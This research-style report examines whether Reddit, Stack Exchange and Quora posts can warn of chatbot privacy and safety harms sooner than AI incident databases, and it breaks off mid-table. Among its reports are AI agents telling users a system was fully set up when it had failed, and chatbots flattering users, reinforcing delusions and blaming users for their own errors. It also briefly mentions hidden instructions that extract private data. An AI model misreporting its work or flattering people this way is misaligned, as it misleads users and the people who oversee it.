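# Can public question-and-answer forums give early warning of chatbot harms? A comparison with AI incident databases

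## What would count as early warning of a chatbot harm?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI launched the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots for purposes including work, health questions and companionship. Some users come to harm. For example, a chatbot may show one customer's data to another, or encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. Few laws require anyone to report such events, so the public record consists largely of news stories, which editors and software gather into databases, and users' online discussions. These discussions began early, with the ChatGPT section of the discussion site Reddit opening one day after ChatGPT launched.

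### Forums, incidents and signals

A forum is a public site where users post questions or experiences and other users answer. Quora, Stack Exchange and the Chinese site Zhihu are question-and-answer sites in the narrow sense, because each page starts from a question. Stack Exchange, a network of sites on separate subjects, has strict rules about which questions qualify. Its programming site, Stack Overflow, tells people to avoid questions with no actual problem to solve, such as "I'm curious if other people feel like I do." A user worried by something a chatbot did wants to ask a similar question. In a guide for newcomers, Stack Overflow (2013) said its dislike of chit-chat and pure discussion was likely to surprise them.

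Reddit is looser, with many thousands of communities, called subreddits, where questions appear among complaints, stories and jokes. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT subreddit, and it marked 5,568 of them, about 4%, as requests for help. A search for only these requests would miss most of what people write there. X, formerly Twitter, is a feed of short posts rather than a forum, but it is a useful comparison because likes and reposts can spread one complaint to a great many people within hours.

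The usual vocabulary for AI harms comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. For example, it is an incident if a fault makes a chatbot show a stranger someone's medical questions, but a hazard if an engineer finds the fault before any conversation gets out.

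An incident database is a public, structured collection of incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review them and group them into incidents. One entry from 2026 concerns an AI note-taking tool that reportedly added false drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers news automatically. The AIID's stated subject is "harms or near harms", so a near miss that AIM classes as a hazard can be an incident in the AIID. In both databases, an incident is something that somebody has reported, and an entry does not establish that the AI system was at fault.

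Forum posts also report fears of harm, which fit neither definition well. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. One came from a person who had used a chatbot as a therapist, had since deleted the account, and was "terrified" that the chats would leak. The researchers count such fear as an adverse effect in its own right, which seems fair, but it is very weak evidence of a leak.

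The remaining term, signal, comes from drug safety. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which screens the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, defines a signal in *What is a signal?* as a hypothesis with enough support to justify further assessment. A signal typically draws on more than one report, and it does not show that the medicine caused the effect. For chatbots, a signal is likewise a pattern in reports strong enough to justify an investigation. An early warning is a signal that reaches someone who can act on it in time to prevent harm.

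### From the harm to the warning

A forum can give such a warning only if six things happen: the harm occurs, the person harmed notices it, blames the chatbot and writes about it, someone notices the post, and someone able to change the system hears of it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters between a harm and a database entry. In epidemiology, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) puts similar steps on a timeline, from exposure to a germ, through first symptoms and the first visit to a pharmacy or doctor, to the alert, the investigation and the intervention. Each interval is a delay that someone can measure and perhaps shorten.

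The chain can fail at the first step because people also post when no harm has occurred. For example, a chatbot can invent a name and address, and the user may mistake them for a real person's data.

Chatbot harms can be hard to notice. When a chatbot exposes a user's conversation, that user sees nothing unusual; only the person who finds it on their own screen does. Some users in Rowe and colleagues' collection had relied on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, which reported success when they had failed. One user had repeatedly read that a system was "fully set up" and learned only by testing it that a main part did not exist. Flattery can also go unnoticed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who detected it in ChatGPT by giving the same prompt to rival chatbots or by posing as a second person,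 which most people presumably don't do.

A user who does notice something may blame their own mistake or another piece of software, or may not know whether it counts as harm. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, cite an earlier study whose participants had this doubt, especially when they did not know what other people had experienced. Such doubt is a good reason to ask in public, but many users will not. On the ChatGPT subreddit, users post what they feel is "worth posting about", as Dai, Garcia and colleagues put it, and novelty and strong emotion both make people more likely to post. Users are less likely to post about dull or embarrassing harms.

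Someone then has to find the post. Rowe and colleagues started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits over 18 months, far more than any team could read, so they used a language model to sift them. Without such a tool, a post has to be popular to be noticed, and Dai, Raji and colleagues note that a serious flaw affecting a small group may never produce a popular post. The post must also reach someone who can fix the problem, and even one with thousands of readers may not. Forum posts have no fixed route to such a person. In drug safety, by contrast, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre sends its signals to national regulators, who, as its *Communicating signals* explains, decide whether to warn the public, change the patient information or withdraw the drug.

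Losses compound at each step. If half of the remaining cases passed each of the five steps after the harm, about 3% would reach someone who could act.

### Four measures

Four measures make it possible to compare a forum with a database:

- Coverage = real harms that the source records ÷ all real harms
- Lead time = date of a later event, such as the first news report, − date on which the source showed the harm
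- Precision = flagged reports that describe a real harm of the kind sought ÷ all flagged reports
- Reach: did the report get to someone who can change the system, and did that person act?

Coverage and precision are plainer names for two established measures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls them sensitivity and predictive value positive in its guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance. The guidelines apply both measures to single cases and to outbreaks, and a system can do badly at one level and well at the other. The CDC also warns that precision may fall as coverage rises, because broader detection picks up more false positives.

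Other statistics can be mistaken for these two. Rowe and colleagues report that their filter had a precision of 0.70 and a recall (the share of relevant posts it caught) of 0.97. Both figures measure how well the filter identified posts about AI harms, not whether the harms took place or how many harmed people never posted. The recall figure is also based on a check of 50 accepted and 50 rejected posts, and the published numbers imply that one of the 50 rejections was wrong. The filter rejected about 5.1 million posts. At the same error rate, it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and recall over the whole collection would be closer to 0.8, though one error is too few for a reliable estimate.

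An invented case illustrates the four measures. On 2 March a company updates its chatbot, and a fault starts showing some users pieces of other people's conversations. On 3 March someone posts about it on a forum. By 6 March there are eight similar posts, enough to justify an investigation. Nobody at the company reads them, but a reporter does, asks the company for comment on 11 March and publishes a story on 12 March. The company repairs the fault on 13 March, and an incident database adds an entry on 17 March, based on the news story.

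The company later finds from its logs that the fault exposed 400 people's conversations, 260 of them after 6 March. Of the forum's 50 posts about the fault, 30 describe real exposures, each of a different person, and 20 are mistakes by users who had forgotten an old chat of their own or had seen text the chatbot had invented. The news story and the database entry describe four victims, all real.

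| Measure | Forum | Incident database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage (people) | 30 ÷ 400 = 7.5% | 4 ÷ 400 = 1% |
| Lead time over the news story | 6 days | −5 days |
| Precision | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% |
| Reach | Yes, through a reporter, after five days | No, the repair came first |

If coverage means only that a source recorded the event at all, it is 100% for both sources. Lead time depends just as much on the definition. The forum was nine days ahead of the news counting from the first post, but people recognise one post among thousands as a warning only in hindsight. Counting from 6 March is fairer and gives a lead of six days. Those six days did little to help the victims, although the company could have spared up to 260 people if it had acted on the eight posts at once.

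In a real case, only the company would have the total of 400, and often even the company doesn't have it. Epidemiologists sometimes use a method called capture-recapture to estimate a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose the company's support desk had confirmed 40 exposures, and three of them were also among the 30 on the forum. The estimate is 30 × 40 ÷ 3 = 400. The method assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for forums and news-based databases when reporters find their stories on forums. The overlap is then larger, which makes the estimate too low.

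### Finding a harm and counting it

Discovering a new kind of harm takes very little data. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' collection described an AI tool that inserted API keys (credentials one program uses to access another) and internal web addresses, apparently from "a completely different user's environment". If the account is accurate, it gives an engineer a reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't show how many customers the fault affected.

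To say how common a harm is, one needs the exposure: the number of people or conversations that had the opportunity to be harmed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things, which one can write as a product:

reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that people report

If monthly posts about leaked chats rise from 30 to 90, the posts alone cannot show why. The chatbot may have become more likely to leak chats, it may have three times as many users, or a news story may have prompted more people to post.

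A sixfold rise in database entries is compatible with a falling rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from the rate of harm for chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over such thoughts rose from about 4 million to about 12 million between those years, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates of harm are probably too high, because they rest on OpenAI's results for deliberately challenging conversations, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. Their simulation gave only a 59% probability that the share had fallen.

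According to the CDC guidelines, a system that misses most cases can still track a trend if the share it misses stays steady, but on forums that share changes. Posts about basic product use, such as trouble logging in, became less frequent on the ChatGPT subreddit over three years, even though the number of ChatGPT users grew enormously. Dai, Garcia and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that the product had become ordinary. Posts about a harm could become less frequent in the same way while the harm spread among users.

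The method used by Mengesha and colleagues has the opposite weakness. They concede that it will not identify new ways for harm to arise, since the analyst has to name the harm before estimating it. False alarms also matter less when looking for new harms than when estimating known ones. Someone looking for unknown faults might gladly read 19 false alarms to find one real leak, but counting all 20 posts would overstate the reported leaks twentyfold.

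## What privacy and safety harms do users describe on forums?

Reddit users who complain about chatbots mostly complain that the chatbots get things wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, searched 51 subreddits for discussion of seven chatbots from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to June 2025. Seven of the subreddits were about particular chatbots, 24 were about AI more broadly, and 20 were large general-interest communities such as r/AskReddit. The search returned 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments. Removing duplicates, posts that named none of the chatbots, and comments of ten words or fewer left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

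A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then identified each mention of a risk and the chatbot it concerned, and assigned the mention to one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI defined by NIST, the US standards agency. There were 32,302 mentions. The last two columns of the table list the chatbots that users linked with a category more or less often than chance would explain, given how often they mentioned each chatbot overall.

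| NIST category | Share of mentions | More than expected | Fewer than expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable (errors, inconsistent answers) | 58.4% | Qwen, Llama, Gemini | DeepSeek, ChatGPT |
| Accountable and transparent (unclear rules, prices or features) | 16.4% | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| Secure and resilient (attacks, outages, usage limits) | 9.3% | DeepSeek, Claude, Llama | ChatGPT, Qwen, Gemini |
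| Safe | 6.4% | ChatGPT | DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini, Llama, Mistral |
| Fair | 4.5% | ChatGPT, DeepSeek | Qwen, Claude, Llama |
| Privacy | 3.9% | DeepSeek, Gemini | Claude, Qwen, Llama |
| Explainable | 1.2% | ChatGPT | Llama, Qwen, Mistral |

Privacy and safety together make up about a tenth of the mentions, or about 3,300, but the boundaries of these categories are loose. The researchers put "data leakage" under security, and a false answer about a medicine could easily count as a reliability problem. The safety category also includes complaints about energy use, and its largest theme is pornographic output.

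The differences between chatbots reflect the mix of complaints about each one, not the rate of harm. Claude's users wrote a great deal about outages and other disruptions, which lowers the share of complaints about everything else. Claude's small share of privacy complaints is therefore weak evidence that it protects data better than Gemini does.

The small categories are also the least certain. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of the 200 entries they checked. If that rate held throughout, about 4,200 mentions are in the wrong category, more than three times the number assigned to privacy. A sample of 200 would contain only about eight privacy mentions, too few to show how well the model recognises them.

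Counts like these show which problems users recognise and what words they use for them, which helps anyone deciding what to search for. They can't establish how common a harm is, because the total amount of chatbot use is unknown and researchers usually can't tell from a post alone whether its account is true. Li and colleagues also collected top-ranking posts, so their figures overrepresent complaints that other users found interesting.

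### Privacy: what companies do with data, and what leaks

In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) looked closely at privacy complaints in a single community, r/ChatGPT. They used all posts and comments from December 2022 to July 2024, about 2.5 million in total, and trained a classifier on 1,200 that they had labelled by hand. The classifier flagged 30,240 posts and comments (1.2%), by 18,851 users, as about security or privacy. In testing, about one in six of the flagged items was a false alarm.

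The researchers read 440 of the flagged items closely to draw up a list of concerns, then had another language model, GPT-4o, apply the list to all 30,240:

- what data the company collects: 43.7%
- the security of the chatbot, of applications built on it and of the code it writes: 28.9%
- use of the data for training, or sharing it with others: 22.5%
- unclear or inadequate privacy controls: 11.1%
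- compliance with privacy law: 9.6%
- how long the company keeps the data: 9.5%

The figures add up to more than 100% because one post can raise several concerns.

Most of these concerns are about what a company does deliberately. A typical user objects that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless people opt out, or doubts that a deleted chat is gone. These complaints may be serious, and a regulator might want to hear them, but users don't need a forum to discover a training policy they can read themselves.

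Some posts describe data reaching the wrong person. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. One user on r/ChatGPT reported titles that did not open when clicked. Another saw titles of conversations they had never had and asked whether someone had hacked their account. A third planned to delete their account once they got a refund. OpenAI acknowledged the bug and fixed it.

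Other accounts are harder to interpret. One user asked ChatGPT to summarise a text about charisma and received what looked like a stranger's private details. Earlier research has shown that language models can reproduce personal data from their training material, but ChatGPT may also have made the details up. Several users were alarmed when ChatGPT named their town or university, which they did not remember telling it. They suspected that it was reading their phone's location or their browsing history. Ali and colleagues compared the main concerns with company documents and published research, and found no support for the idea that chatbots read GPS data without permission. The users may well have described ChatGPT's responses accurately and been wrong only about the cause.

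Privacy concerns can also increase when no data has leaked. After Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, users on r/ChatGPT discussed data sharing with third parties more, and some expected Microsoft to bring in advertising. A monitor that only counted privacy posts would have recorded the investment as a privacy problem.

In much of the remaining privacy talk, users advise one another. Zaman, Joshi and Wu (2025), in *Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT*, selected by hand 426 posts and about 1,900 comments from r/ChatGPT, r/privacy and r/OpenAI, written between November 2022 and May 2025. Users warned each other that OpenAI stores what they type, and agreed to treat ChatGPT like a public place. Some shared instructions for turning off the chat history, and more technical users recommended running a model on one's own computer. Others had given up on privacy and saw its loss as something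 they exchanged for convenience.

Zaman and colleagues call the warnings "risk signaling", which differs from a signal in the drug-safety sense. A reminder that OpenAI stores conversations, for example, repeats known information and gives an investigator nothing new to look into. The researchers conclude that online communities can be "early sites for detecting" privacy problems with AI. That may be right, but they did not check whether any problem appeared on Reddit before it was known elsewhere.

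### Safety: bad advice and states of mind

Plainly dangerous advice makes up only 0.8% of mentions in the seven-chatbot study, or about 260 in two and a half years. About 50 of those involve harmful medical advice. One user was fixing a fault on a website when ChatGPT suggested switching off a protection that stops malicious sites from stealing data. It did not mention the danger, but the user knew enough to recognise the mistake.

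This is probably typical. People who post about bad advice already know it was bad, often before acting on it. Someone who followed the same suggestion and left a website exposed might never link the exposure to the advice. In the OECD's terms, many of these posts describe hazards more than incidents.

Users say more about what chatbots do to people's state of mind. In the seven-chatbot study, psychological and behavioural effects are the largest group within the safety category, at 2.3% of all mentions, and emotional reliance is the most common theme in that group. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, looked at one likely cause, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They searched r/ChatGPT with 73 words related to flattery and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. After reading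 a selection, they described five concerns:

- ChatGPT reinforces delusions.
- It recasts a situation in a way the user did not intend.
- It blames users for its own mistakes.
- People become dependent on it.
- People use it as mental health support with no professional involved.

Some accounts are first-hand. One user described a disagreement with a colleague to ChatGPT, which approved every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided that the conflict had been imaginary and that following the advice would have made it real. Another user, who has health anxiety, asked ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a companion paper on the same posts, quotes this user as saying that ChatGPT provided the figures without question and offered to continue, and that this kept the anxious spiral going.

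Distress when a company changes the model is a less obvious harm that appears in both the sycophancy research and the seven-chatbot study. One user recovering from a traumatic childhood had come to call ChatGPT "mom" and felt that an update had taken her away. Li and colleagues quote someone who compared an update to watching a friend being slowly lobotomised. A developer testing a new version for wrong answers would probably miss this problem, because the answers may all be correct.

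The most serious accounts tend to be about someone other than the poster. One user wrote that a friend with existing mental health problems had become psychotic after months of using ChatGPT and had declared a mutual friend a prophet. Another described a friend who quit a job, withdrew from other people and believed that the characters created with ChatGPT were world-changing code. A third described a partner who sent ChatGPT photographs of meals for approval and planned to cancel therapy after the therapist advised stopping.

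A friend or partner may be the best available witness to delusions and dependence, since the person affected often sees no problem. But friends and partners usually have not read the conversations, so they have to guess what part the chatbot played. One user blamed a language model for the behaviour of a cousin's former spouse in a custody dispute but was only "nearly certain" that the spouse was using one, so the post is very weak evidence about chatbots.

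Users and researchers can also disagree about whether something is a harm. A neurodivergent user told the subreddit that ChatGPT helped organise scattered thoughts and explain them to others. The user admitted to a kind of dependency but defended it as a relief from having to hide every day. Although the user was mostly grateful, Noshin and Sultana list this account under unsupervised psychological support, one of their five concerns.

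### Which posts can warn anyone?

Users' posts, even those on the same subject, fall roughly into four kinds: accounts of first-hand harm, worries about something that might happen, requests for help, and general opinions. The examples below paraphrase posts and comments from r/ChatGPT.

| Kind of post | Data exposure | Misleading advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-hand harm | Someone finds unfamiliar conversation titles in their chat history. | Someone with health anxiety asks for illness figures, gets them without question and feels worse. |
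| Worry | Someone is scared that a future breach will leak their information. | Someone fears that students who get constant praise will wrongly think themselves exceptional. |
| Request for help | Someone asks how to keep their company's code private. | Someone describes a mother who has become hostile to any disagreement since getting used to ChatGPT's approval, and others suggest remedies. |
| General opinion | Someone asks who cares if a stranger overseas knows their personal data. | Someone says that language models only repeat patterns, so people should check three sources. |

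The post about unfamiliar titles is the most useful of the eight. It describes something that should never happen, so even a few such posts justify an investigation. Other users can check their own screens to confirm or contradict it, and the company can check its records. The post also says the titles did not open when clicked. This suggests that the fault affected the list and not the conversations, so an engineer could start with the list.

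Some first-hand accounts are even easier to check. One r/ChatGPT user had built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files that other people can use. It kept revealing those instructions and files, even though the user had told it not to. OpenAI staff could have tried to reproduce this within minutes, without knowing who the user was or whether to believe them.

The post about health anxiety is also first-hand, but it is a much weaker warning. ChatGPT did what the user asked, and the figures may have been correct. Whether it should have withheld them depends on what it could infer about the user and on what a chatbot should be expected to do, which people disagree about. The developer already knows that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will give some of them bad or unsuitable advice every day. A warning would have to show something more specific,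 such as the same dangerous answer given to many people or a sudden change after an update. That usually requires many posts with enough detail to compare them.

The worries and opinions in the table do not report events, so they cannot warn of one. They can still show a company that it has explained a policy badly, as when many people ask whether deleting a chat really deletes it. Many users also fear that hidden instructions could make a chatbot reveal private data. Security researchers have shown that such attacks work, and their research gives better warning than the users' posts.

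Requests for help need more care, because a question can contain an observation. Two questions on Quora are examples, though neither is about chatbots. One person had discovered a breach of confidential data at a company and asked what they should have done about it. Another had ordered cheques online, saw an advertisement for cheque printing on Quora two hours later, and asked how that was possible. A filter that selected complaints and ignored questions would miss both. The mother in the table is a similar case, since the post that drew the advice also describes a possible harm. It is therefore better to check whether a post reports something that happened before considering what its writer wanted.

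### How many posts are of each kind?

None of these studies counted the four kinds separately, so the number of first-hand harms among the tens of thousands of posts is unknown. Li and colleagues' own examples show that their total mixes very different posts. Their model recorded a complaint that Gemini breaks working code, which is a first-hand problem. It also classified a remark that people support AI brands like rival teams as a fairness risk, and a comment arguing that DeepSeek had done nothing wrong over copyright as an accountability risk. Someone who works for a government body asked how OpenAI would convince organisations that their data was safe, and the model classified this question as a security risk. What the researchers call "user-reported risks" therefore includes posts that raise a topic without reporting a problem.

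Ali and colleagues came closer to a useful division by sorting the main concerns into valid ones, ones that the company had since resolved, and misconceptions. However, they sorted types of concern rather than individual posts, and did not count the posts in each group. They also described four attitudes among users (cautious, inquisitive, dismissive and resigned), again without numbers. The inquisitive users ask for help and the dismissive ones offer opinions, but a person with any of the four attitudes could have a leak to report.

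In their sycophancy research, Noshin and Sultana used word lists to estimate that about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4% addiction. These percentages are less informative than they look, because a word list cannot distinguish someone who has become dependent on ChatGPT from someone describing a friend's dependence or someone who thinks chatbots are addictive in general. The percentages also cover only posts and comments that the researchers found by searching for words about flattery, so they do not apply to the subreddit as a whole.

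Dai, Garcia and colleagues' study of r/ChatGPT gives a rough figure of 4% for requests for help, but that includes help of every sort, even with writing prompts.

The most careful classification of questions is in *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (Shiri, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), but it uses 1,645 Quora questions about digital privacy gathered in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched. The researchers drew a random sample of 313 and discarded 38 that were off topic or had no answers. Of the remaining 275 questions, 135 asked for opinions, 104 for facts and 66 for guidance, with some counted more than once. The researchers coded the questions by hand and met repeatedly to settle disagreements.

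AI rarely comes up in these questions. One user asked how AI and machine learning were affecting internet privacy. The researchers placed this question in a group of 21 about particular technologies and products, including one about TikTok and one about Quora itself. The most common subject, in 118 questions, was how to protect one's privacy, either in general or with a particular kind of tool such as a private browser. The researchers also marked 56 answers as containing personal experience, but this category includes the writers' preferences and habits, such as recommending a password manager they use, as well as things that had happened to them. Anywhere from none to most of the 56 answers could describe privacy harms.

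The evidence about chatbots from Stack Exchange is early and includes little about harm. For *When Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Intelligence*, Sun, Wang and colleagues collected 17,957 posts mentioning ChatGPT from 173 Stack Exchange sites, up to June 2023. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. It produced six topics, mostly about programming, studying and working with ChatGPT, and about asking and answering questions on Stack Exchange. Six topics were too few to pick out a rare harm among nearly 18,000 posts, even if a few dozen users had described one.

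Sun and colleagues also used a program to measure the emotional tone of the posts and concluded that opinion of ChatGPT was generally positive or neutral. Their own check casts doubt on the positive part of that conclusion. They labelled 82 posts by hand and judged six to be positive, while the program labelled 31 as positive, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 50 posts. Tone would also be a poor guide to harm, since someone can report a data leak in neutral language. Moderators on Stack Exchange often remove poorly rated questions, so they could have deleted a clumsy first report of a harm before the researchers collected any posts.

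## How do incident databases learn of chatbot harms, and what do they miss?

Incident databases do some of the sorting that the forum studies did not do. An editor or a program has to decide that an event involved harm, or something close to harm, before it counts as an incident. This makes entries easier to use than a large collection of posts, but most chatbot harms probably never become entries.

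### From a report to an entry

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), the process starts with a person. The website of the AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the steps:

1. Someone fills in a web form with the address, author, date and full text of a source, usually a news article.
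2. An editor asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did it help to cause the harm? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate?
3. The editor searches the existing entries. Another article about the same event joins the existing entry. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant", and other qualifying events get a new entry.
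4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the developer, the system and the people harmed.
5. Researchers can later add classifications, such as the type of harm.

To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They classify a report of a danger with no actual event as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed both categories two years after AIID's launch, when reports that did not meet the incident criteria had piled up in the review queue.

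The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) does not depend on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software has done the work in this way since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related groups a day.
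2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on a summary.
3. The models then label each article from its full text, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
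5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with the new one.

The OECD's page gives two daily totals for incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. AIID's editors record what the sources allege without investigating the events themselves, and use words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute.

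In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. A third database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), relies on public submissions and manual review, as AIID does. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three databases as they stood in September 2026. It removed AIM entries that involved no actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC and the other 6,129 were only in AIM.

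MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents already in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and adds no new ones. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the AIID reports and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 types of harm. These include psychological harm, but the ratings cover single incidents, not harm that builds up across many events. AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a similar tool that also stores a short reason for each decision. The tool still makes mistakes, but people can use these reasons to check them.

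### Can a forum post become an entry?

AIM collects only from news outlets, so a harm described in a Reddit post can enter it only after a journalist writes about that harm. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves.

AIID accepts social media posts, but ranks them last among four kinds of source for starting an entry. Official documents, independent reporting, and specialised or local sources all rank higher. Editors can use a first-hand post "when it is the only direct evidence and can be preserved or corroborated". They try to avoid screenshots and reposts that nobody can trace to an original.

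Many forum posts would also fail the five questions. For example, one r/ChatGPT user recognised that ChatGPT's advice to switch off a website's protection was dangerous, and AIID normally treats a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. The users who saw strangers' conversation titles in March 2023 had a stronger case, because they could name the system, the date and the private information it disclosed.

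A problem doesn't become an incident just because many people post about it. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is unavailable count as an incident only if the outage has serious consequences. Under AIID's rules, research that finds a pattern across many posts but identifies no particular event is an issue rather than an incident. A forum could therefore provide a signal worth investigating that doesn't qualify as an incident.

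Even when a post qualifies, someone has to submit it. Mengesha and colleagues report that AIID had received 5,866 submissions, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors had read an article and passed it on, though some used alerts or searched in other languages. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former AIID editors. Whether AIID learns of a harm on a forum may therefore depend on whether one of a few dozen people reads that forum.

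### Two harms on the way to a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The table applies them to two cases. The first is the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had spent months in an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case. The second comes from the r/ChatGPT user whose partner sent ChatGPT photographs of meals for approval and planned to cancel therapy.

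| Filter | The boy's death | The partner's dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | A death is unmistakable. | The change is gradual, and the partner may experience it as help. |
| Attribution: someone recognises the AI's part in it | Months of conversations point to the chatbot. | An existing illness could explain the same behaviour. |
| Recording: evidence exists and survives | There are conversations, news reports and court documents. | The chats are in a private account, and the partner can delete them. |
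| Disclosure: the evidence reaches someone who reports it | A national newspaper covers the case. | The other partner describes it on Reddit. |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | AIID's volunteers and AIM's software both follow the news. | AIM does not collect forum posts, and no volunteer may see this one. |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A death fits both definitions. | With no clear date or documented injury, an AIID editor might reject it or record an issue. |

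The boy's attachment to the chatbot was a slow harm too. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message is dangerous enough to break a safety rule. The case became public because he died. If he had spent the same months isolated and unhappy but survived, his case would probably have failed several of the filters.

People cannot report even a dramatic harm as an AI incident until they know that a chatbot played a part in it. In October 2024 an attacker in Zürich stabbed three five-year-old boys, and the attack was public knowledge from the start. The AI Incident Database lists a September 2026 news report about the indictment, according to which the accused student had used ChatGPT in planning the attack.

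According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm is most likely to become an entry if it is sudden, new and clearly due to AI, and if its victims are vocal, speak English and have money and other resources. They contrast this with a hypothetical credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the problem.

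### When the facts are unclear

Even a well-reported harm can be hard to turn into an entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor also has to decide whether to record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

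Chatbots make the second problem worse, because one fault can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. AIID's variants are meant to record such repeated harms, but nobody submits a separate report for each user who received the same false answer. One entry may therefore stand for one victim or for thousands, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Society as a whole can be harmed without any identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues cite reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. In 2024 they wrote that AIID counts such cases as incidents. The 2026 guide classifies a statistical pattern without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. Such a change can alter the number of recorded incidents even if the harms stay the same.

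Some facts, such as which version of a chatbot a user spoke to, are missing because only the company has them. Others are lost for good, for example because nobody kept the logs. Even complete logs might not show whether a person would have died without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some uncertainty to remain even if the law requires companies to report incidents.

They argue that databases should record uncertain cases anyway, as aviation and cybersecurity do. One classification scheme used with AIID separates known causes of a failure from potential ones. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors can revise the entry or remove it from the incidents. This seems better than waiting for proof, but the comparison with aviation is limited because, as Richards and colleagues note, specialist teams investigate aviation accidents, while AI incident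 databases have no investigators and depend mainly on the press.

### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm also shows how much a count can depend on its source. The researchers compared their estimate of US conversations with the matching entries in both databases and checked how many of those entries were about individual people.

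| Count | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
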